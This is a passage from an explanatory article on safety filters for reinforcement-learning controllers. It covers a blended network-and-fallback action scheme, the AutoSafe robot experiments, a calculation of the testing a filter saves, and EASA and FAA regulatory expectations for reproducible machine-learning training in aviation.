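a = (1 − w) × network action + w × fallback action

The weight w rises from 0 in clearly safe states to 1 at the safety boundary. The variance of the exploration noise scales with (1 − w)², so exploration decreases as the state nears the boundary. Training also adjusts how late and how steeply w rises. The network influences the action until w reaches 1, so it keeps receiving a gradient until then.

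AutoSafe had no violations on any of the four tasks, and its cart-pole runs were about as consistent as those of SAC alone. But on the four-legged robot, its runs varied more than those of the other two methods. A filter can therefore keep every run safe while some runs remain much less useful than others. Cao and colleagues also trained a policy on a real cart and pole in three runs, with the policy running 50 times per second on a Raspberry Pi, and report that it learned safely.

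A filter can greatly reduce the testing that the network needs. Suppose 3,000 hours of testing without an unsafe proposal support a rate of at most one per 1,000 hours. If the filter independently misses no more than one unsafe proposal in a million, unsafe proposals get past it at a rate of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour. This calculation depends on independence, but a faulty sensor could mislead both the network and the filter, and the FAA's guidance asks applicants to consider such common causes. The one-in-a-million figure must also be supported, either by about three million successful interventions or by a proof.

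### What regulators ask about repeatability

In the objectives of its concept paper, EASA asks applicants for evidence that their training process is reproducible. It also asks them to analyse the stability of the learning algorithm, and the accompanying text lists random initialization, the optimization method and the tuning of settings as possible sources of instability. Other objectives cover how the finished model responds to disturbances such as sensor noise throughout its intended operating conditions, and how it copes with adverse conditions. EASA thus treats consistent training and consistent behaviour as separate matters, so an applicant who showed only that one controller passed its tests would not have addressed the consistency of training.

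These objectives don't set a minimum number of training runs or a limit on acceptable spread. The concept paper is also not definitive guidance. It mainly covers supervised learning, with some objectives for unsupervised learning, and its objective on reproducible training applies only to supervised learning. EASA left reinforcement learning to a later version. Even for supervised learning, EASA said it would not initially accept machine learning in items at the two most critical assurance levels.

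Formal rules are following the same order, with supervised and unsupervised learning first and reinforcement learning later. EASA published NPA 2025-07 in November 2025, according to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA's page describes it as a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA will extend the framework to reinforcement learning later. A second proposal, planned for 2026, was to apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* places a third issue of the concept paper in a phase of work from 2024 to 2027.
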